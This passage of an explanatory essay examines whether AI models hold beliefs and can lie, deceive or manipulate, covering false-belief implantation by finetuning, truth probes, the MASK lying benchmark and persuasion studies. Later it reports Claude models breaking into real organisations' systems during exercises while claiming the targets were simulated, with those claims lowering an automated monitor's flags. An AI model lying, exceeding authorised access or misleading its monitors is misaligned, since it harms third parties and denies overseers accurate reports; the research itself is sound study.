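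But a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a statement. The researchers found that one stricter probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations, which suggests something short of full belief. It also relied on features for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been responding to that difference. Similarly, a person might remember a true newspaper story as astonishing without doubting it.

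Training a model on documents can also change much more than one belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on unrelated web text before and after such training. When this difference was added back into a small model trained on false baking facts, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a cake recipe. Mixing ordinary text into the training documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, mostly removes these traces.

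In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that training can make models more credulous in general. They trained Qwen3 14B on documents that mentioned invented organisations. Afterwards, the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, the android maker in *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, although the documents had nothing to do with that company. A model like this might accept an implanted fact partly because it has become worse at telling fact from fiction.

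Slocum and colleagues reduced this problem by beginning each document with a tag that the model saw but didn't learn to produce. In Nutter and colleagues' tests, the tag roughly halved the average probability the model gave to fictional things being real. They got about the same improvement without the tag by training the base model on the documents and then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished model. This second method lowered the probability for the Tyrell Corporation to 18%.

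### One model that accepts any fact

Training a model separately for each fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever they placed between special markers in its instructions. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact between the markers before each document. Then they gave it false facts it had never trained on, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

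The main measure, the belief rate, is the proportion of responses that act on a fact given in the prompt without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase therefore added about 0.1. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the test easier. On false statements from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

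The model also defended the false facts it was given. In a similar experiment with OLMo 2 7B, the false fact was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a question cited Apple's own history page, which gives Cupertino in 1976, the model attributed the confusion to a 2006 rebranding that it had made up.

The model was less resistant to push-back than models trained on a single fact. In one test, a user objected twice, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative sources. The model still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

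The belief rate counts any mention of the prompt as a failure. This makes sense if the aim is to imitate knowledge from the original training, but it is too strict as a general test of belief. An assistant that says the 10:40 is cancelled "according to the railway's notice" is giving its evidence, which isn't a sign of doubt. The strictness matters most for the larger Qwen3.6 27B, which acted on about 90% of the facts. Its rate of doing so without citing the prompt was at most 20%, but it may have cited the prompt because it was following an instruction or being honest about its source.

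Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief using a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model's intermediate activations are making more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. For the original model, the average count was 0.53 just after it read a false fact between the markers and 0.007 after a true one. For the trained model, it was 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one, so the trained model no longer seemed to register the false facts as false.

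This could mean that the model believed them, or that it had stopped checking anything between the markers. When the researchers put other false statements in the instructions without the markers, the trained models' counts were over 0.3, but adding the markers brought them almost to zero. The count for a particular fact also didn't predict whether the model would defend it under push-back.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a fact without mentioning the prompt, even in its chain of thought. The belief rate rose further, and the model kept its position in 55% of the push-back conversations, up from 47%. But they warn that the reward was almost the same as their main measure. The model could have earned it by learning not to mention the prompt, without believing the facts any more than before. In one failed run, it reached a perfect belief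 rate by writing almost no reasoning.

### Why training on answers can't guarantee honesty

Instead of searching a model for its beliefs, developers could train it to report them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee this. It distinguishes a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which gives what the system itself considers most likely. If someone asks about *Y*, the answer *y* is honest when

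Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the system observes)

for every other possible answer *y′*, using the system's own probabilities. An assistant that relies on a false notice can therefore be honest without being truthful.

Suppose a company trains the travel assistant by checking its answers against the railway's website, which happens to be right throughout training. An assistant that reports its own best judgement gets full marks, and so does one that predicts what the website will say, so the training doesn't favour either. Later, after a breakdown, the website still lists the 10:40 as running, but the assistant can see from live tracking data that the train hasn't moved. An assistant that reports its own judgement says that the train is cancelled, while one that predicts the website says that it is running, even though it has the information to know better.

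The theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would make mistakes in some other situation, and the training method doesn't favour any one of the systems that perform equally well. Training *may* then produce a system that imitates the evaluator rather than one that answers honestly. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern that a system can learn, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator, because repeating the mistakes earns a higher reward than honesty.

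These results assume that the system has beliefs, which the proof represents as a causal model of the world. They also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the system isn't mistaken about what it directly observes, and that each question clearly refers to one variable. Without shared variables, honesty would probably be harder to achieve, since the system might have no concept that matches the question. The assumption of indifference is easier to dispute, because a real training method might happen to favour honest systems, for example if honesty is simpler to learn. Developers would need evidence of that.

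The theorem covers only methods that depend on behaviour, so it doesn't apply to rewarding a model according to a truth probe's output. But a similar problem arises in training the probe, because its labels also come from people. A direction for "true" and a direction for "people would call this true" give the same results on every statement that people can label correctly. And if developers trained the assistant to score well on the probe, it might learn to change the activations that the probe reads without becoming more honest, much as Sutradhar and Roger's model could have raised its belief rate by not mentioning the prompt.

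### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions and criticised earlier probes for each optimising only one of them. Newer work covers more of the conditions, with uneven results.

The evidence is strongest for accuracy, at least on simple facts. Poulis and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on single facts about cities and on pairs of such facts. They were less reliable when the model had to keep track of intermediate results, as in deciding whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe might therefore work for "the 10:40 is cancelled" but fail for "she can still reach her meeting by noon", which depends on several facts.

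The evidence that models represent truth coherently is mixed. Probes at the right layer now work on negated statements, but *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tested statements reworded to look less like training text, concludes that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to that text. Models can also treat implanted facts inconsistently. Slocum and colleagues' model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, then correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This doesn't rule out belief, since Geraldine's beliefs about her son are just as divided, but it makes it hard to say which law the model takes to be true.

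*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested uniformity using probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. This is good evidence of a common pattern, but the probes may respond to whatever is the correct thing to say on a subject. One of the fictional statements counted as true was that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor, and people who know this don't believe that Frodo existed.

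The same probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting when the model had changed an answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Ying and colleagues call these changes lies, though a model might reasonably trust someone with a doctorate in the subject. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together worked on these cases, so a general direction exists. But researchers may miss it unless they already have examples of the lies they want to catch.

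Use is the hardest condition to establish. The false cake temperature affected code, advice and estimates, which shows that training on documents changed something the model relies on, but that may not be the direction a truth probe finds. Ying and colleagues tested whether the model relies on such directions by pushing its activations along them. Pushing along directions specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model may therefore not use the direction that best meets the uniformity condition to produce its answers.

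## Whether a system needs beliefs to lie or deceive

If a truth probe contradicts the travel assistant's message, we have reason to suspect a lie. But philosophers usually define lying by what a speaker believes and intends, and a probe gives no direct evidence of intention.

### What the definitions require

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definitions. To lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false.

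A lie can therefore be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the man is elsewhere. By chance the comrade is in the cemetery, and the guards find him. The prisoner lied, but he didn't deceive the guards about where his comrade was. Lying doesn't require that anyone believe the lie, as deception does. Someone can also deceive without making a statement, for example by packing a bag so that a thief thinks they are going on holiday.

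On one common account, even making a statement requires beliefs and intentions. According to Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, a speaker has to believe that her words can express a proposition, and intend her listener to think that she is using them to express it. On this account, a system with no beliefs or intentions couldn't state anything, so it couldn't lie.

Other philosophers have proposed weaker definitions:

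| Definition | What the speaker must believe | What the speaker must intend |
|---|---|---|
| Lying (traditional) | That the statement is false | That the listener believe it |
| Lying (Thomas Carson) | That the statement is false or probably false; in one version, not believing it is enough | No intention to deceive, but the context must guarantee the statement's truth |
| Lying (Roy Sorensen) | Nothing, but the speaker must not believe what she asserts | No intention to deceive |
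| Deceiving (traditional) | That the belief she causes is false | To cause that belief |
| Deceiving (Carson's weaker version) | Nothing, but she must not believe it is true | To cause that belief |
| Deceiving (Chisholm and Feehan) | Nothing | Nothing |

Carson gives an example of a lie told without an intention to deceive. A student who cheated tells a dean that he didn't, knowing that the dean won't believe him but punishes only students who confess.

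If the sceptics are right that language models believe nothing, Sorensen's definition oddly makes every assertion by the assistant a lie, including the true ones. A sceptic can avoid this by denying that a system without beliefs can assert anything. Carson's weaker definition of deception is easier to apply. Under it, Michael deceives Gertrude if he has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces her that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. An assistant could deceive a traveller in this way without any belief about her train, though it would still need an intention. Chisholm and Feehan don't require even an intention, so a faulty departure board would seem to deceive people too, unless only agents can deceive.

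### Four explanations of one message

"The 10:40 is cancelled" could be a lie, a misleading truth, an honest error or a remark made without regard for the truth.

The assistant lies if it believes the train is running and sends the message to make the traveller think otherwise. If it relied on yesterday's notice, it made an honest mistake.

A true message could also mislead. Suppose the railway has cancelled the 10:40 but is running a replacement at 10:45, and the assistant mentions only the cancellation so that the traveller will buy a ticket for the 9:15. In a similar case discussed by Mahon, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. He has, but she also went on a date with him last night. On the traditional definition she hasn't lied, because she believes what she said, but she has deceived John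 if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino.

Finally, the assistant may have produced the sentence because it sounded right, whether or not it was true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk "bullshit". Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his explanation that a bullshitter may not want to deceive us about the facts or about what he believes, but necessarily tries to deceive us about what he is up to. For example, a student who pads an essay with impressive claims he hasn't checked wants the reader to think he is trying to get things right.

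Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that "bullshit" describes the output of language models better than "lies" or "hallucinations", because the models are indifferent to whether their outputs are true. However, Frankfurt's bullshitter has an intention, which a model may lack. Hicks and colleagues therefore separate "hard" bullshit, which involves an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference. They think that models clearly produce at least one kind. In a *Correction* to the article (2024), they still say they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions.

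The charge of indifference fits a base model well, since it will continue a false text as readily as a true one. It fits the travel assistant less well if the assistant checks the railway's website and writes "cancelled" only when the site lists the train as cancelled. We can distinguish honest error, lying and indifference by changing the circumstances. If the assistant made an honest error, it should withdraw the message once it reads a correction. If it was lying to earn a commission on the 9:15, it should keep sending the message after reading the correction but stop when the commission ends. If neither change makes a difference, it looks indifferent to the truth.

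### Defining deception by what a system does

Some researchers want to study deception by AI systems without first deciding whether the systems have minds. Park and colleagues' *AI Deception* (2023) counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than seeking the truth. This definition covers both systems that have worked out that deception will promote a goal and "mimics", which repeat common mistakes from their training data. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some people will deny that a mimic deceives anyone, because it may not "know" it is causing false beliefs.

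The definition therefore includes some cases that look more like errors. It also excludes an isolated lie and a lie that nobody believes. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), borrows from the study of animal signals and describes deception as inducing false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the system. This description excludes a lie told purely to spare a user's feelings. It also leaves unclear whether the assistant benefits from a commission that goes to its company.

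Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, warn that if "deception" covers any output that causes a false belief, the term no longer distinguishes random falsehoods from those that respond to incentives. They still use it broadly, partly because researchers often can't tell which kind they have found, but reserve "strategic deception" for a system that can tell the truth and selectively doesn't when rewards or instructions favour a falsehood. Such behaviour could come from examples in the training text, rewards during later training or instructions in the prompt. It is useful to find out which of these caused it, whether or not we say that the system intended anything.

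Another approach, which Jones and Bergen mention briefly, keeps the words "belief" and "intention" but defines them by behaviour. In a 2023 paper, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues treat an agent as believing a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the first agent doesn't believe. This is Carson's weaker definition, with behavioural tests replacing mental states.

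In a small illustrative game, an assistant can see whether the 10:40 is running, but the traveller can't and trusts the assistant. The assistant earns 3 points if she takes the 9:15 and 1 point for an accurate message.

| Message | What the traveller does | Points if the 10:40 is running | Points if it is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancelled" | Takes the 9:15 | 3 | 4 |
| "Running" | Waits for the 10:40 | 1 | 0 |

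The assistant does best by always writing "cancelled". Suppose the train is running. The traveller takes the 9:15, as she would have done if she had seen that the train was cancelled. If she had seen that it was running, she would have waited. So she believes, falsely, that the train is cancelled. The assistant doesn't believe this, because it would have sent the same message whatever it saw.

To test for intention, we ask what the assistant would do if she were certain to take the 9:15 whatever it told her. It would earn 4 points for the truth and 3 for the falsehood, so it would tell the truth. It therefore sent the false message to get her to take the 9:15, and by this definition it deceived her.

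The traditional definition requires that the assistant believed the train was running, and the message alone doesn't show this. Suppose the assistant also claims refunds, but only for trains it can see are cancelled. If it doesn't claim one for the 10:40, it is acting as though it had seen that the train was running, and we can say it believes the train is running.

The behavioural test of belief sometimes counts people as believing things they don't, because a traveller who takes the earlier train just to be safe acts as she would if she had seen a cancellation notice. The test also misses false beliefs that don't affect what someone does. A two-line program could play the assistant's part in the game, which anyone who thinks deception requires a mind will see as a fault. This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the traveller can rely on the messages.

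### Testing whether pressure produces lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. Earlier tests of "honesty" often measured only whether answers were true, so a model could score higher just by knowing more. MASK scores accuracy and honesty separately.

Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

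1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. Separate, neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times. If the answer is yes or no, two more questions approach it indirectly. The model counts as having a belief only if its answers agree.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

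Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do cases where the model has no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues also avoided prompts that offered new evidence, because these might change what the model believed. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of the six kinds of example, unlike the others, has no separate step to elicit a belief, because the instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. The assistant would be in this position if its instructions included the railway's notice and told it to hide the cancellation.

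Among ten leading models in March 2025, the share of responses that were lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases. No model was clearly honest more than 46% of the time, because many of the answers that weren't lies were evasive. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, so the figures don't show how often current ones lie.

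Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic scoring agreed with their labels 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its earlier statement was true. Its answers matched the benchmark's result in 83.6% of cases.

MASK measures whether a model's statements contradict its beliefs, but it doesn't test for an intention to deceive. Ren and colleagues built that intention into the examples by choosing situations where the text could plausibly mislead someone. A critic could say that a model writing as a company's press officer is playing a part. GPT-4o's later admissions don't settle this, because an actor would also admit off stage that her lines were false. But unlike a play's audience, the readers of a false press statement don't know that it's a performance.

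MASK also runs its neutral questions and its pressure prompt in separate conversations. If beliefs belong to individual instances of a model, it may be comparing one instance's beliefs with another's statements. This matters less for widely known facts than for judgements that the model makes anew each time.

### Tracking what the listener believes

A speaker who intends to change someone's belief seems to need some grasp of what that person already believes. Psychologists call the ability to understand people through their beliefs and desires theory of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, could use this ability to plan what to say.

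In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target is missing four of them. The target will choose the persuader's favourite if it learns two particular facts, but a different proposal if it learns everything. The persuader therefore has to reveal the right facts and withhold the rest, which is close to misleading with truths.

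Sometimes the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. Otherwise it had to ask. The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. The next targets were people playing a role with assigned values, and the last were people with their own values. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded:

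| Target | o3, had to ask | Human persuaders, had to ask | o3, could see | Human persuaders, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the target knew. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. Yet it persuaded people about as well as human persuaders did, or better. With people in assigned roles, it asked only 0.4 questions per game and still succeeded half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after the same conversations, and found that o3 would have persuaded it in only 2% of them.

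In the role-playing games, people never made a worse choice than the program would have, and they made a better one in 19% of games, so they weren't simply gullible. They also sometimes volunteered what they cared about, so o3 didn't have to ask.

Some of these results rest on few games, and the 94% figure comes from only 18. Moore and colleagues also note that o3 may have failed against the program because it was bad at planning over several steps, rather than because it lacked a model of the target's mind. It did well when it could see what the target knew and valued, so it could evidently use that information.

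The assistant might therefore mislead a traveller without working out what she believes, because almost anyone who reads that their train is cancelled will believe it. The assistant could intend to deceive her if that requires only aiming at the effect such messages usually have, but it might not if that requires a plan based on her own beliefs.

### Mistake, recklessness or deceit

In 2026 several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. When Anthropic reported three of these incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the real targets for part of a simulation. In September Anthropic revised this judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed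 based only on what Claude said it believed.

The clearest case was Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated. If it believed this, it made a mistake, though perhaps a careless one. Anthropic later showed separate instances of the same model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and those instances judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the signs, but what it had already done seems to have biased how it read them.

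Anthropic also replayed the incident from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan. With stronger signs that the target was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it continued about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was real, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

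This looks more like recklessness, which doesn't require believing that the target is real. At one point, when asked, the model put the probability that the target was real at 5%. At 5%, going ahead makes sense only if the harm to a real target would be less than 19 times the benefit of completing the exercise (0.95/0.05 = 19). A system that goes ahead when the possible harm is far greater is reckless, even if it sincerely thinks it is probably in a simulation. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding, the model lowered its estimate to 2% or less without any new evidence.

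The model was deceitful only if it took the target to be real and wrote the opposite to mislead someone. There is some weak evidence of a mismatch between what it wrote and what it took to be true. A tool that describes the model's activations in words gave signs of "this is real" in 19% of the actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, though such tools can invent things. The model also admitted possible harm more often when told its answer was a private note (27% versus 13%). But Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal what it had done, and no evidence that it knew its reasoning was misleading.

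Ward and colleagues' test suggests that the model mistook the system for a simulation. The model acted as it would have if it had observed that the system was simulated, and it mostly stopped once it was told plainly that the system was real. The test provides little evidence about whether the model was unsure if the system was real, and the charge of recklessness depends on that.

Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour depended instead on whether it believed it had permission. It usually said that its target was a real company, but also that it was allowed to attack it. In replays, evidence that the company was real made no difference, while a notice forbidding access cut how often the model engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%. The model was wrong about being authorised, and it was reckless because it hardly ever checked.

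Mythos 5's reasoning could also have misled others. Anthropic tested an automated monitor, itself a language model, on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation, and about 50% when Anthropic removed those claims. Causing a false belief in this way could count as deception on Chisholm and Feehan's definition, if the monitor has beliefs. The traditional definition also requires that Mythos 5 disbelieved what it wrote and meant its reader to believe it.

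## What it means to change a belief by bypassing reasoning

A traveller who believes a lie that her train is cancelled can still reason well from it, correctly concluding that she needs another train. Someone could also influence her without saying anything false, for example by making her too anxious to check. Philosophers disagree about which of these influences are manipulation, and about whether "bypassing reasoning" accurately describes what they have in common.

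### Persuasion, coercion and everything else

In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) borrows a definition of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. A rationally persuades B if A gets B to adopt an attitude only by giving B reasons for it, B adopts it because she recognises some of those reasons, and A intends all of this. The travel assistant meets the first two conditions if it shows the traveller the railway's notice and she changes her mind because of what the notice says. It doesn't meet them if she ignores the notice and agrees because the assistant sounds confident.

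Coercion works through force or threats that a rational person could hardly be expected to resist. A company could coerce the traveller into taking the 9:15 by threatening to cancel her return ticket. A similar threat couldn't make her believe that the 10:40 was cancelled, because it would give her a reason to say so but no evidence that it was. Coercion therefore matters much less for beliefs than for actions.

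*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that an influence can be non-rational without being manipulative. It uses cases like that of someone who dresses up for a job interview to make a good impression, although one smart outfit is poor evidence of what he is like at work.

### Rival accounts of manipulation

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. A message saying "Drink Coke", flashed too briefly for anyone to notice, would clearly do this if it made people buy the drink. But such techniques are almost certainly much less powerful than people imagine, and few everyday examples of manipulation resemble them. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists ten tactics that one person might use on another, including charm, guilt, nagging and making the other person doubt their own judgement. None of them completely bypasses that person's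 ability to deliberate.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It works by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions evidence that people agree to an operation more readily when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording to get a patient's consent is relying on an effect that the patient won't notice. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides nothing, and many people would call that manipulative too.

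Robert Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and a jealousy that nothing she has done justifies. On this account, deception is manipulation that aims to produce a faulty belief.

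Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whether to judge influence by what the influencer thinks is appropriate or by what is actually appropriate. Suppose a campaigner frightens people about a danger that he sincerely believes in but that doesn't exist. He has manipulated them by the second standard but not by the first.

Other philosophers see at least some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to keep the doctor's goodwill, without being convinced that he needs it. Pressure can change what people do without changing their beliefs, so this account is less relevant to belief than the others. In 2025 Noggle tried to unify pressure and trickery by arguing that both work by inducing mistakes. Someone who gives in to pressure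 makes the mistake of acting against her better judgement.

Finally, Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent because they use whatever method works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person they are influencing. A booking company would do this if it tried several messages and kept the one that sold the most seats on the 9:15. The winning message might be the railway's notice, which gives travellers an excellent reason to switch. Klenk's account seems to imply that the company still manipulated them. It is therefore better suited to judging the company's conduct than to determining whether a traveller formed her belief badly.

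Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover all these cases. Shlomo Cohen thinks that influences can only resemble the clearest examples of manipulation more or less closely. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, we should identify what worries us about an influence and ask whether influence of that kind is objectionable.

### Whether manipulation really bypasses reasoning

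Suppose the assistant tells the traveller that if she takes the 10:40, her colleagues will be left waiting in a meeting room because of her. Her guilt works partly through her reasoning, because her colleagues' time is a real reason to leave early, but she may now give that reason too much weight. Fear can work the same way. Graphic warnings about smoking frighten people without telling them anything new, yet they draw attention to a real danger and aren't obviously manipulative.

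Lies also depend on the listener's reasoning. If the traveller couldn't infer from a cancellation that she needed another train, there would be no point in lying to her about it.

Trusting an expert raises the opposite problem. If a station manager tells the traveller that a signal failure has stopped the 10:40, she will probably believe him without asking for evidence, skipping most of the reasoning she could have done. People learn much of what they know this way, so if skipping reasoning were enough for manipulation, most teaching would be manipulative.

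A defender of the bypass account can reply that the traveller has reasons to trust the manager. He works at the station, and she would stop believing him if he had been wrong all week. So her belief depends on her assessment of reasons, though these are reasons to trust a source rather than evidence about signals. The defender can also accept that a lie doesn't bypass reasoning and say that deception is a separate wrong.

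The defender can treat bypassing through guilt and fear as a matter of degree. Suppose the railway's notice alone raises travellers' average degree of belief that the 10:40 is cancelled from 0.1 to 0.6, while the notice with a flashing countdown raises it to 0.8. The countdown isn't evidence about whether the train is running, so the extra 0.2 seems to have bypassed their assessment of the evidence, even if the first 0.5 of the increase didn't. An experimenter could measure this by showing the two versions to different groups, but would also have to check that travellers didn't take the countdown as a sign that the company had better information.

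Other philosophers agree that manipulation is hostile to reason but don't describe it as bypassing reason. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons in order to make her respond badly. Iago's plan, for example, works only because Othello draws conclusions from a misplaced handkerchief. Renzo's account explains manipulation by lies and guilt more easily than the bypass account does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that an account like his must specify which kinds of reasons manipulation interferes with, since philosophers recognise many, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential ones.

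### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

If rational persuasion has to be intentional, a system without intentions can't persuade anyone either. McKenna responds that AI is a persuasive technology, like radio, and that the company behind it does the persuading. This works well when the company has chosen what it wants people to believe, but less well when an algorithm tries out thousands of messages and keeps those that sell the most tickets. This process might select the message about the colleagues in the empty meeting room, though nobody at the company has written or read it.

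People can apparently manipulate others without fully intending to. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want and be reckless about how you do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and seem designed to, but Joan does not consciously intend this.

The accounts have different implications for a system that has no intentions at all:

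| Account | Can the system manipulate? |
|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Yes, if all that matters is the route by which the belief changed |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if "hidden" means hard to notice; no, if somebody must have hidden it |
| Trickery | No on Noggle's 1996 version, which requires an attempt; yes if a faulty mental state is enough |
| Pressure | Yes, if imposing a cost is enough; no, if the pressure must be deliberate |
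| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the way it operates shows no concern for giving people reasons |

A critic might say that a system without a mind can't be indifferent to reasons, any more than a falling rock can. Sven Nyholm more cautiously calls what such systems do "manipulation-like" influence. We could also hold the designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent such influence. On an interpretationist view, the assistant may have intentions after all, since the goal of selling seats might best explain what it writes.

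The answer affects whom we should blame, but the traveller may form her belief in the same way whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers can therefore study how she formed it without first settling what, if anything, the system intended.

### Four checks for experiments

The disputes between these accounts suggest four questions about a change of belief that researchers can investigate by experiment. Each concerns a feature that worries at least some philosophers, but using any of them as a test gives the wrong answer in some cases.

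Researchers can test whether an AI system's influence depends on the truth of its claims by having it argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others. If an assistant raises travellers' confidence that a train has been cancelled by 40 percentage points when it has been cancelled and by 38 when it is running, its influence hardly depends on whether the claim is true. But travellers who have no way to check would respond the same way in both cases even if they reasoned perfectly.

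This check also misses manipulation that uses only true statements, such as the surgeon's choice of wording. In another example, from Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023), Anna is trying to convince Bob of her strongly pro-choice view of abortion. She believes what she says and gives him accurate reasons, but she deliberately leaves out true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and argues that it disrespects Bob's autonomy, since he would want to judge for himself whether those facts matter. This objection doesn't apply if Bob has a compelling reason to expect a one-sided case, as a jury does from a lawyer.

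**Is the person aware of the influence?** Researchers can ask people what changed their minds, or warn some of them about a technique beforehand and see whether it still works. These methods should detect many framing effects, but they miss guilt trips and nagging, which people usually notice. Self-reports are also unreliable. The people with insomnia in Storms and Nisbett's experiment knew they had taken a pill but denied that it had affected their sleep. Some unnoticed influences are harmless, such as a clear typeface that makes a timetable easier to follow.

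**Can new information correct the belief?** Suppose a false message raises the traveller's degree of belief in the cancellation from 0.1 to 0.8, and reliable evidence that the train is running then lowers it only to 0.5. More than half of the increase remains after the message has been discredited, which suggests that something else is sustaining the belief. But many lies pass this check, because people drop the false belief as soon as they learn the truth. A belief may also survive for good reasons, such as other evidence for it or grounds to distrust the correction.

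**Would the person endorse the change if she knew how it came about?** The traveller would probably be content to learn that she had relied on a station manager with a good record, but annoyed to learn that a countdown had swayed her. Breakey applies a similar "sunlight test". Rational manipulation fails this test because it works only without the other person's understanding and consent.

People may nevertheless approve of an influence that was manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away only because Irving manipulates her. She may be grateful, though it would have been better to help her in some other way. An influence may also change the standards by which a person judges it, as when someone becomes so attached to a chatbot that she approves of whatever it does. Conversely, a person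 may resent a fair argument because it led her to give up a belief she cherished.

The message about the traveller's colleagues shows why researchers need more than one check. The message may be true, she may know exactly how it is affecting her, and it may stop influencing her as soon as she hears that the meeting has moved. In that case, researchers would find a problem only by asking whether she endorses the influence.

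### Whether AI persuasion threatens rational agency

McKenna considers a favourable case, in which AI systems give people genuine arguments for conclusions that the systems' owners accept. He finds it hard to see what would be irrational about changing one's mind in response, since that is updating on new evidence. We often judge an argument partly by how much we trust its source. But people also lie and make mistakes, and McKenna sees no reason to think AI systems are generally less trustworthy than we are.

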